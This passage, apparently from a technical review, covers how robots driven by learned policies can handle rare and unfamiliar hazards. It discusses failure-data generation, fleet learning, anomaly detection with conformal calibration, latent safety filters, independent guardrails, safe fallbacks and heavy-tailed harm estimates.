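| 2,000 more ordinary training examples | 16% |
| Making a new plan after each failure | 24% |
| 20 examples generated around the failure | 86% |

Twenty examples of the right kind helped far more than 2,000 ordinary ones. This is the best evidence for the optimist's view, because it shows that a robot may need very little extra data once someone knows what is missing. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other prediction models. A real robot succeeded around 80% of the time, in ten trials for each number of objects.

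The improvement also carried over to some situations absent from training. In a task of moving several objects together, the system succeeded in 87% of trials with three objects, 81% with five and 71% with seven, although it had never trained with five or seven. New camera angles had little effect on performance. However, all of these situations closely resembled a failure that had already happened.

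The method would miss failures like the one with the looped cord. The simulator represents each object as a simple shape, such as a block or an open box, sized to match the camera image. A power strip and a plant pot would become two separate shapes, and moving one would leave the other standing. Because the simulated result would not match the real one, the software would attribute the failure to a gap between simulation and reality, and Huang and colleagues leave such failures out of the retraining. Their simulated scenes also vary only the positions of objects, not their weight or friction, and the method has not yet been tried on liquids or soft objects.

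### Generating hazards before they happen

Engineers can also simulate a hazard without waiting for the first accident. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose inserting faults, such as a blocked sensor or a failed cooling system, into a detailed simulation, then automatically varying the lighting, camera position, people's poses and sensor noise. Because the software creates each scene, it can also label the danger. The approach could produce thousands of examples of an event too dangerous to stage, but Odinokov and Yavorskiy report no experimental results.

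Thousands of simulated scenes may contain only one kind of hazard. In the kindergarten example, the simulation varies the size of the table, the weight of the can and the lighting. This variation should help a robot keep cans away from the edges of unfamiliar tables, but it does not prepare the robot for a hazard the engineers did not list, however many scenes they generate.

A *world model* could reduce the need for such a list. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what will happen next, often as video, and engineers can use it to generate new situations for a robot to train in. But the recordings limit which kinds of situation it is likely to generate. In the kitchen with 1,000 hazards, 10,000 recordings contain about 95 of them. If a world model reproduced those recordings faithfully, a million new episodes would give the robot more practice with those 95 hazards but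 none with the rest.

Generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data. One trained on separate recordings of towels and burners could show a damp towel lying over a burner, but it would also have to predict that the towel catches fire. If every recorded towel stayed intact, the generator would probably show this one staying intact too, and a robot trained on that episode would learn that the arrangement is safe. Robot data make this mistake more likely because they mostly show successful work.

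A conventional physics simulator can produce outcomes that nobody has recorded, because it calculates them from rules. If its rules for weight and contact are accurate, it can show that a new stack of pans will topple. Someone must program the reaction between bleach and ammonia before the simulator will show them producing toxic gas.

Training on other sources can fill some of these gaps. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues suggest that internet text, images and videos of people might reduce the need to endanger anyone to collect robot data. A world model trained on videos of kitchen fires might well predict what happens to the towel. The robot would then depend on other people having filmed fires that resemble the one in front of it.

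### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Pretraining covers a wider range of situations than the other sources. A vision-language-action model's robot recordings may not include a blanket on a space heater, but its language model has probably trained on many warnings about heaters and blankets. The combined model could therefore recognise many hazards that no robot has encountered.

Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of knowledge with *ASIMOV-2.0*, a benchmark based on real injury reports and on safety limits from industrial standards. According to Odinokov and Yavorskiy's summary, every model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's physical limits, the physics and the images together. The models did worse with video than with text, and the smaller models that could run on a robot did worse than the large ones. Further training on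 written reasoning about safety improved the results substantially, which suggests that some of the weakness can be fixed. Today's best models are newer than those tested and may well score higher.

It is hard to say whether the test situations were new to the models, which had probably trained on accounts of similar accidents, even if not on these particular reports. Injury reports also describe accidents that have already happened, mostly to people using their own hands. A robot can cause other kinds of accidents, as when the stirring robot tipped its bowl while trying to keep it from sliding.

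These were tests of judgement, and a robot can judge a situation correctly and still act badly. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues distinguish three ways for this to go wrong:

- **The plan is wrong.** For example, a robot may decide to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance.
- **The plan is fine but the movement is harmful.** A robot may correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps and then crush them with its grip.
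- **The reasoning and the movement disagree.** A robot may describe a sensible plan and then do something else.

The planners that identified the danger to a person's hand but cut the banana anyway made a mistake of the third kind, even though they only had to choose from ready-made skills. A vision-language-action model also has to produce the movement itself, which it can't learn from warnings about space heaters because they contain no examples of arm movements.

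Some hazards are also hard to identify from images alone. Gao and colleagues point out that software can outline an object in an image without revealing what constrains its movement, and that an image can show an object's shape but not its exact weight. A robot could recognise both the power strip and the plant pot and still miss that they are tied together. They also note that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. If the robot tugged gently at the strip and felt resistance, it could stop before the pot fell. But a policy would not learn to tug first from a demonstrator who has only moved loose strips.

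### Combining familiar movements

A robot may not need a new demonstration for every precaution. Moving an object away, turning a knob or backing off would deal with many household hazards, and a robot that could do all three might only need to choose the right one. Whether this works depends on how well current robots combine familiar movements in new tasks.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a newer general model from Physical Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model matches the earlier specialised models on laundry, espresso and boxes. It can also train on failed or slow attempts, because each recording comes with a description of its quality. It folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which there were no folding recordings. The movement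 was already familiar to the model from plenty of folding data recorded on other robots.

The company's main example was putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% without guidance and 95% when a person guided the robot. The robot could apparently make each movement but seldom worked out the sequence on its own. Such guidance is promising for safety because a second model that detected a hazard could replace the person and guide the robot through the precaution one step at a time.

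Treating this as evidence about unfamiliar hazards has two problems. First, air fryers did appear in the training data, though rarely. Physical Intelligence found two episodes in which a robot closes one, and a public dataset included a robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. Second, the company concedes that its data are now so large and varied that it can hardly tell which tasks are truly new. This makes it harder to test any claim about unfamiliar situations, including the claim that a robot can't handle them.

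The other problem is that instructions may come too late. A robot handling a sweet potato can safely wait for its next instruction, but a pan may slide off the stove in under a second. In the π∗0.6 robots, the part that chose the next subtask ran less often than the part that produced movements, which issued commands 50 times a second. Step-by-step instructions are therefore more likely to help with hazards that a robot can remove before it starts, such as the blanket on the heater, than with accidents already in progress.

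### Learning from a whole fleet

When many robots share one policy, a failure in one home can become training data for all of them. Companies already improve their robots this way to some extent. In a February 2026 post by Physical Intelligence, a partner company that packs customers' orders reports better success rates and speed with each new generation of models, and less work for the people who intervene remotely. These self-reported results cover everyday order packing and don't separate familiar failures from unfamiliar ones.

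Customers can also add their own data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a test version of a service that lets other developers upload recordings and train the company's latest models for their own robots. A failure in one customer's warehouse will help another customer's robot only if the recording, or what a model learned from it, goes into a model they both use.

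A large fleet could cover many rare hazards quickly. The 10,000 robots in the earlier example together do 100,000 chores a day, so in the kitchen with 1,000 hazards they would meet each hazard about once a day. After one day they would have met 63% of the hazards, and after a week probably all but one. A single household would need more than a lifetime to collect this much experience.

However, the fleet learns about each hazard by encountering it, and someone then needs time to notice the failure, find the cause and retrain the policy. Gao and colleagues add that engineers should validate a retrained policy before releasing it, and that adapting to something new can damage earlier abilities. If all this took a month, the fleet would meet each hazard about 30 times before the fix arrived, which might be acceptable for spilled water but not for fires.

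A fleet helps much less if the danger is spread over many more kinds of hazard. Suppose there were a million kinds, each occurring in 1 chore in a billion. The fleet would meet about 100 hazards a day, nearly all of them new. Even if engineers fixed every hazard perfectly on the day it first appeared, they would cover only about 36,000 kinds in a year, and the fleet would still meet about 96 a day. Fixes that worked for whole families of hazards could reduce that number much faster, so the value of fleet learning depends heavily on how well each fix generalises.

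## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and responding to it

Practice, simulation and fleet learning prepare a robot for more situations, but not for all of them. If the robot could recognize an unfamiliar situation, it could slow down, stop or ask for help without knowing what the danger was. This would protect people even from hazards that no engineer had listed. But the robot would have to recognize the situation in time, without so many false alarms that its owner switches the detector off, and it would then need a safe way to respond.

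### Four signs of an unfamiliar situation

The most direct sign of an unfamiliar situation is distance from the training data. Software measures this distance by comparing the current image with a stored numerical summary of the demonstration images. If all the demonstration images show a tidy counter and a cat is now sitting on the counter, the distance increases.

Disagreement among models is another sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Engineers train several networks on the same recordings, starting each from different random settings. The networks' outputs tend to differ more where the recordings don't determine the answer.

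A robot in an unfamiliar situation may also keep changing its plan. A policy that uses action chunking predicts a stretch of movement, then predicts another that overlaps with it. Statistical temporal action consistency (STAC) compares the two predictions for the steps they share. If the robot planned to pass to the left of a pot and a moment later plans to pass to the right, its training may not cover the scene.

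Finally, engineers can train a classifier on recordings of failures. It can learn to recognize dangerous scenes rather than merely unusual ones, but only if the dangers are similar to the recorded ones. The ILeSiA risk estimate partly overcame this limit by adding its own uncertainty to the predicted risk. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a monitor that separates known failures from anomalies using two predictive models, one trained on successful runs and the other on failed runs. If neither model can predict what the cameras show, the robot has probably met something new.

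None of these signs measures danger itself. Suppose the power strip's cord is looped around the plant pot, hidden behind some leaves. The image looks almost the same as in the demonstrations, the networks all predict that the strip will come away freely, the plan stays steady, and no recorded failure looks like this. All four detectors could miss the problem until the pot starts to move.

### Choosing when to raise an alarm

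An anomaly score is only useful with a threshold. *Conformal calibration* is a way to set one from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives a small example, with 19 successful runs per task:

1. Run the robot successfully 19 times, and keep these runs out of the detector's training data.
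2. Write down the highest anomaly score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable share of ordinary runs with a false alarm, here 5%.
4. Sort the N recorded scores from low to high and take number (1 − 0.05)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With N = 19 this is number 19, the highest score of all.
5. In use, raise an alarm whenever the score goes above the threshold.

This works because each of 20 ordinary runs from the same source is equally likely to have the highest score. A new ordinary run therefore has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of scoring higher than the other 19, whatever kind of score is used.

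The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the engineers might have recorded. With any one set, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If the software replaced the anomaly score with a random number, the robot would still raise false alarms in 5% of ordinary runs but catch only 5% of hazards.

Even the limit on false alarms holds only if the robot is used in conditions like those it was calibrated in. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which applies the method to STAC, requires the calibration runs and later runs to be independent samples from the same distribution. A new home with darker worktops can break this assumption, and then every ordinary chore might set off the alarm. A hazard that nobody recorded also breaks it, because it comes from a different distribution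 than the calibration runs, so calibration can't show how high such a hazard will score.

### Unusual scenes and dangerous scenes

Most unusual scenes are harmless, so a detector that flags anything unusual will often interrupt the robot unnecessarily. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) try to separate harmless anomalies from failures with a detector called FIDeL. It needs at most a few dozen demonstrations and no recorded failures.

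FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and uses a pretrained vision network to convert each patch into a list of numbers. For every moment of the task, it stores the average and spread of these numbers across the demonstrations. As the robot works, it compares the current image with every stored moment and keeps the best match, so the robot can work faster or slower than the demonstrator without causing an alarm. Conformal calibration sets a separate limit for each moment and patch.

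If too many patches exceed their limits, a vision-language model decides whether the robot may continue, based on the current image, the matching demonstration image, a heat map of the strangest patches and a description of the task. The tests included harmless oddities, such as a person walking past in the background, and real failures, such as a spilled cup and a dropped soldering iron.

Rolland and colleagues tested the anomaly score on ten tasks that a person performed through a robot, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. A randomly chosen abnormal image scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one 70.5% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On a soldering task performed by a trained policy, the figure was 86.7%, compared with 53.6% for STAC.

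The complete detector, with the vision-language model, flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and 25.2% of those that didn't. An episode contains many images, so unless the false alarms fall in a few episodes, most ordinary chores would have at least one. The false-alarm rate might be lower in daily use, because the test recordings were designed to include many oddities.

The results also don't show how much warning the robot would get. Flagging an image of a spilled cup counts as a correct detection even though the coffee is already on the table. Similarly, the surgical detector's main detection rate counts only alarms raised after a failure has begun. *PREFAIL*, the system that slowed an arm carrying an object on a tray, used a stricter test, counting an alarm as correct only if the arm could still stop in time.

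The vision-language model receives only images that the anomaly score has already flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't add an alarm for a dangerous scene that looks ordinary. Because the detector matches each image to any moment of the demonstrations, it can also miss familiar actions done in the wrong order, such as pressing the right buttons out of sequence.

Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, defines a silent failure in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) as a robot acting with high confidence on a wrong picture of the world. In one example, a warehouse robot driving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of floor that it can rely on being clear. The planned movement looks sensible because the robot's out-of-date map shows an open aisle.

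Detectors could learn to notice small differences that matter. *SAFECAST* (2026), a failure detector for vision-language-action policies, uses contrast sets for training and calibration. A contrast set usually consists of nearly identical examples with different correct answers. One for the household robot might include a power strip with a loose cord and the same strip with its cord around the pot. Someone would first have to think of that pair, though, which again requires a list.

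### When most alarms are false

Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 episode in 10,000, and the detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary episodes. A million episodes contain 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

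The next table covers a range of false-alarm rates. The last column follows from the calibration method, which needs at least 1/α − 1 successful runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of α.

| False-alarm rate per ordinary episode | False alarms in a million episodes | Share of alarms that are real | Successful runs needed for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 99 |
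| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 9,999 |

The table is optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 99% throughout. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms normally means missing more hazards.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, pausing at every alarm is worthwhile as long as the accident is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless pause. A scald is far worse than 100 ten-second delays. Calling a person at every alarm costs more than pausing, but a company could afford it. A fleet that does 100,000 chores a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones. At two minutes each, handling them would take about 34 hours a day, or roughly four people working eight-hour shifts. Each person would have to stay alert through about 250 alarms per shift, of which two or three would be real.

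The 99% detection rate is the more doubtful assumption. Engineers can measure it for hazards they have staged, but not for the unforeseen hazards the detector is meant to catch.

### Looking ahead with a latent safety filter

A robot also needs a way to respond to an alarm. A *latent safety filter* combines the alarm with a response, using a world model to predict the result of each action. It learns this model from camera images, unlike the filter that kept a knife away from someone's arm, so it can also deal with spilling or toppling.

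The filter compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state z. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier, trained on labelled examples of failure, gives each state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the filter then learns a safety value V:

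V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z)}

V is the worst margin the robot will reach from a given state if it always takes the safest action. A tilting vase can have a positive margin because it hasn't fallen yet, but a negative V because no action can save it. When the policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next state. If V in that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the action that leads to the highest V.

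All of this relies on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area in the training data. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. A filter that relied on this model would let the car drive into the area.

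### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Seo and colleagues propose UNISafe, a filter that steers the robot away from states where the world model can't reliably predict what will happen. They train several networks, each of which predicts the next latent state and how spread out the possible results are. The uncertainty u is the spread of all the predictions combined, minus the average spread of the individual predictions.

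The subtraction separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. If every network predicts that a drop of soup will land somewhere within the same 2 cm circle, the result is random but the networks agree, so u is near zero. If one network predicts that the pot will stay put and another that it will fall, u is large.

UNISafe then replaces the margin with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration. When u exceeds ε, the margin turns negative, as it would if the pot had fallen. Because V accounts for future states, the robot can turn back before it reaches the uncertain region.

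Seo and colleagues trained UNISafe on 1,000 safe drives of the simulated car that never entered the forbidden areas. In testing, it correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. When they loosened the uncertainty threshold by 0.3, it detected only 43% of the unsafe states, so detection depends heavily on good calibration.

In a harder simulated task, the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 attempts by the robot and tested them from 1,000 starting positions.

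| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trained on successes only, with everything else treated as unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating ignorance from randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved failures compared with using no filter. The version in the last row failed slightly less often but left many more attempts unfinished. Training on successes alone gave poor results, which suggests that recorded failures are useful even to a filter designed for unfamiliar situations.

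Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that did not account for uncertainty.

These results are encouraging, but only the first car test involved a kind of failure that was absent from training. In that test, failure meant entering an area where the car had never been, so avoiding unfamiliar places was the same as avoiding failure. In the other tests, the training data included failures of the kind the filter had to prevent.

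Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance appears while it works. The second assumption fails if a toddler walks into the kitchen. In a kitchen unlike any in the training data, the robot may have no familiar state to return to.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks inside UNISafe kept making similar predictions, so the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether its safety values are consistent with one another. It also failed, because the values were consistent with an incorrect world model.

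Cao and Bansal's software compares the world model's prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It keeps a list of recent prediction errors and draws a region around the next predicted state that should be large enough to cover most errors of that size. It then searches the region for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. Larger recent errors widen the region, which makes the robot more cautious.

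The software resizes the region after each step as the robot works. In the experiments, the target was for 20% of errors to fall outside the region. The software adjusts an allowed miss rate, lowering it by 4 percentage points if the latest error fell outside the region and raising it by 1 point if the error fell inside. A lower rate makes the next region larger, so a few misses in a row quickly enlarge it.

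Without a cap on the region's size, this *adaptive conformal inference* has a guarantee that does not require conditions during use to resemble those during calibration. With these settings, the average miss rate over T steps is within 17/T of the 20% target. At 15 steps per second, the difference is at most about 2 percentage points after a minute. After one second the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and many accidents happen within a second. Cao and Bansal also cap the region to exclude impossible states, and the guarantee for the capped version again assumes that conditions during calibration and use are alike.

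They tested the filters in a simulation where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With an ordinary world model, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. When they changed the time steps or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often got stuck because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. Their filter had the most successes and far fewer failures than the remaining filters.

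Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed attempts with each filter, for 480 runs in total. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because it detected that the movement was unfamiliar. But when the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the others.

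Prediction error may be the most promising signal for detecting the looped cord. The world model predicts that the power strip will move and the pot will stay still, so the first image of a tilting pot contradicts the prediction. But this signal comes only after the pot has started to move, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive. The learned response could also be wrong. Backing away is usually safe, but here it would pull the cord tighter, so the robot would do better to let go.

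### Independent guardrails

A safety filter trained on the same recordings as the policy may fail in the same unfamiliar situations. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for separate safety components that the policy can't bypass. These *guardrails* should not share the policy's parameters or training objective, and should share as little of its training data as possible.

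They argue, in part, that safety training inside a policy leaves nothing to stop the robot when the policy is wrong, and that no single safety component can do everything. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to stop a moving arm. They therefore propose two gates. The first checks the plan and can reject it or refer it to a person, and the second checks each movement just before the motors carry it out. Engineers could test and update each gate without retraining the policy.

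One objection is that a guardrail has to cover as many hazards as the policy encounters. To reject a plan that leaves a blanket on a space heater, it has to recognise both objects and predict what happens when they touch. In practice, this means using another large pretrained model. Kim, Chen and colleagues concede that such a model may share training data and design choices with the policy, so both may fail in the same situations.

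Even a small overlap between the situations where the policy and the guardrail fail can make the guardrail much less effective. Suppose that a policy does something dangerous in 1 episode in 1,000 and that the guardrail misses 1% of these cases. If the misses are independent of what caused the policy's mistake, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 episodes. But if 10% of the policy's mistakes come from situations that neither model can handle, and the guardrail misses all of those and 1% of the rest, a dangerous action gets through about once in 9,200 episodes, or about 11 times as often.

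Some protections require little knowledge of what might cause a failure. A limit on speed or force makes most collisions less harmful, and keeping hot liquids away from people reduces scalds even if no one predicted why the robot would drop the pan. Such limits are probably the best argument for independent guardrails against unfamiliar failures. But they won't prevent a space heater from starting a fire, and strict limits can make a robot too slow or weak for some chores.

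### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety systems assume the robot can always stop. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot freeze while still holding the pan. They would rather have the robot slow down, keep at least 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and put the pan down somewhere farther away. It would stop to ask for help only if it couldn't keep that distance.

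A fallback can also cause harm when the robot misidentifies what has happened. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot is itself a hazard because the robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance, whereas a robot arm bolted to a table stays upright without power. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer warned that one could fall and crush someone if it lost power. A fall that lowers a 90 kg robot's centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 700 joules, roughly as much as dropping a 7 kg bowling ball from 10 metres. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no one who had been seriously injured or killed by a humanoid.

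According to Mint, the German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding, and to collapse onto itself if it can't. This description comes from the founder, with no test results. Other companies mount the arms on a heavy wheeled base, which avoids most of the risk of falling but leaves the robot unable to climb stairs.

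Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, describes the Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work near people without barriers. If it detects someone nearby, it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting seems a better fallback than cutting the power, but the robot needs working legs and enough power to sit. Legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier around people than similar wheeled machines, according to the report.

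There is no finished international safety standard for these robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, has published the proposal for one, which describes the gaps in existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, the standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

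ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. They aim to publish it around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, listed it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change. The standard applies only to industrial environments, so it won't cover humanoids in homes.

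### Planning so that failures do little damage

A robot can reduce harm without detecting or preventing a failure. If it carries a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, a sudden drop is less likely to scald them, whether the cause is a broken motor, a software crash or a bad grasp. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) propose that robots plan their movements this way.

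For each step of a possible path, their method assumes that a failure happens there and estimates the probability that part of the robot, the object it carries or that object's contents would then harm each nearby person or thing. Weighting each probability by severity gives the expected harm. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total of movement cost plus w times the expected harm, where w sets how much safety counts compared with efficiency.

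Nguyen and colleagues tested only one kind of failure, a simulated arm dropping an object onto a table. They estimated the probability of a harmful drop from how much the carried object, seen from above, overlapped with whatever was below it. Fragile objects had a severity of 10 and ordinary objects 2. They simulated each of four paths 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop, so each path had about 15 drops.

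| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total cost with w = 1 | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The prediction was right about which path was safest and which was most harmful. But the predicted harm was nearly equal for paths 1 and 3, while path 1 did about eight times as much harm as path 3 in the simulation. Some of this mismatch could be chance, given the small number of drops. A dropped object can also bounce or roll, which the overlap from above doesn't account for.

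With w = 1, the planner would choose path 2, which did the most harm in the simulation. If safety counted twice as much, the planner would choose path 3, which is about 6% longer and did 93% less harm. Choosing w is therefore as important as predicting the harm, and engineers would have to choose it without knowing the true figures.

This approach suits unfamiliar failures because the planner can work without information about why the robot might drop something, though it needs information about what is nearby and how badly a drop could harm it. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot has this information, and suggest that vision-language models could estimate it from images. A camera may not show whether a bottle holds hot or cold water, but in that case the robot could plan as though the water were hot.

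## When rare failures account for most of the harm

Engineers need to know which failures do the most harm so they can plan around them or decide what to train a robot for. Kim, Chen and colleagues, citing earlier papers, write that in open-world use "rare but critical failure modes dominate overall risk". Whether this is true of a particular robot depends on how rare those failures are and how much worse they are than common ones. The best records for checking the claim come from robotaxis. Most injuries in those records come from ordinary kinds of crash, but one company's worst accident came from an unusual chain of events that its software misread.

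### Comparing frequency with severity

Suppose the household robot drops a cup in 1 task out of 100, and a cup costs $5. The expected harm from dropped cups is 5 cents per task. Suppose the robot also starts a fire in 1 task out of 1,000,000. If a fire does $1 million of damage, fires add $1 per task, 20 times as much as the cups. If a fire does only $10,000 of damage, fires add 1 cent, a fifth as much as the cups.

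A rare failure outweighs a common one when its severity is greater by more than its frequency is smaller:

severity of rare failure / severity of common failure > frequency of common failure / frequency of rare failure

The fire is 10,000 times less frequent than the dropped cup, so it causes more total harm only if each fire costs more than $50,000, which is 10,000 times the $5 cost of a dropped cup.

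The value of a new prevention skill depends on how much harm the failures it prevents would cause. Suppose demonstrations teach the robot a better grip, which prevents 90% of drops but no fires.

| Expected harm per task | If a fire costs $1 million | If a fire costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $1.05 | 6 cents |
| After training | $1.005 | 1.5 cents |
| Reduction in harm | 4% | 75% |

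In both cases the robot fails about 90% less often, so a count of failures would not show which case the engineers were in.

The comparison has to include all the rare failures together, because a thousand kinds of accident that each happen once in a billion tasks add up to one accident in a million tasks. To find the harm from unfamiliar failures alone, engineers would leave out any rare failure that demonstrators have staged, such as a pan fire.

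The frequency of fires is hard to measure. A $1 million fire adds $1 to the average cost of a task if it happens once in 1 million tasks, but only 1 cent if it happens once in 100 million, and a trial of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly contain no fires at either rate. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, since people disagree about how many minor burns are as bad as one death.

### When a few accidents make up most of the total

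The same kind of failure can also vary widely in severity. A dropped pan may dent the floor, scald someone's foot or start a fire that spreads to the flat next door. Severity is *heavy-tailed* if outcomes become rarer so slowly as their severity increases that a few extreme ones make up much of the total harm.

In this invented example, each tenfold rise in cost makes a failure five times rarer.

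| Cost of the failure | Frequency | Expected number in 100,000 tasks | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 cent |
| $100 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 2 cents |
| $1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 | 4 cents |
| $10,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 0.8 | 8 cents |
| $100,000 | 1 in 625,000 | 0.16 | 16 cents |
| $1 million | 1 in 3,125,000 | 0.03 | 32 cents |

The average harm is 63 cents per task, and the two most expensive kinds of failure account for 76% of it. Because those failures are rare, an average from past records is usually too low and occasionally far too high. About 83% of records of 100,000 tasks each would contain neither kind, and their average would be around 15 cents per task, less than a quarter of the true figure. A record that included a $1 million failure would give an average of more than $10, about 16 times too high.

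The total also depends on the largest failure the table includes. Another row for $10 million failures, with frequency declining at the same rate, would add 64 cents and double the expected harm. A record of 100,000 tasks could not show whether that row should be included.

If each tenfold rise in cost instead made failures 20 times rarer, each row would add half as much harm as the one above it. The $10 failures would then cause about half of all the harm, and 100,000 tasks would be enough to estimate most of it. Whether rare failures cause most of the harm therefore depends partly on how quickly failures become rarer as their cost rises, and there is no general reason for that rate to be the same in a kitchen as in a warehouse.

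Expected harm also gives one $1 million fire the same weight as 200,000 broken cups, which many people would reject. Conditional value at risk, the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of tasks, gives extreme outcomes more weight. The robot in the table has an expected harm of 63 cents per task, and so does a robot that breaks a $63 vase in 1 task out of 100 and causes no other harm. Both average $63 over their worst 1% of tasks, because that 1% includes all their failures. Over the worst millionth of tasks, the vase-breaker still averages $63, while the robot in the table averages about $388,000.

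The two robots' averages differ when taken over any worst fraction of tasks below 1%. Over the worst 0.1%, for example, the robot in the table averages about $627, ten times as much as the vase-breaker. But about half of that average comes from the $1 million failures, and engineers would need records of many millions of tasks to estimate directly how often those happen. A tail measure makes the engineers' priorities clearer, but they still need that data.

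### Many robots with the same policy

A robot that does 100 tasks a day takes 27 years to do a million. A fleet of 10,000 such robots does a million every day, so an accident that happens once in a million tasks happens on average once a day.

Fires do 20 times as much harm as dropped cups, however large the fleet is. This fleet drops 10,000 cups a day, worth $50,000 in total, and has about one fire a day, which does $1 million of damage. With a fleet this size, the company would hear of about 365 fires a year, but most owners would never see one and could reasonably think the robot safe.

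Robots in a fleet also tend to fail together, because a situation that causes one copy of a policy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. Suppose two fleets each cause one fire a day on average. In the first fleet, the fires are independent, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. In the second, a faulty update starts 1,000 fires on one day out of every 1,000, and there are no fires on the other days.

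Both fleets have the same expected number of fires, but the second would probably do more harm because 1,000 fires at once could overwhelm the fire service and burn for longer. The second fleet would also look safer for a while, with a 69% chance of no fires in its first year.

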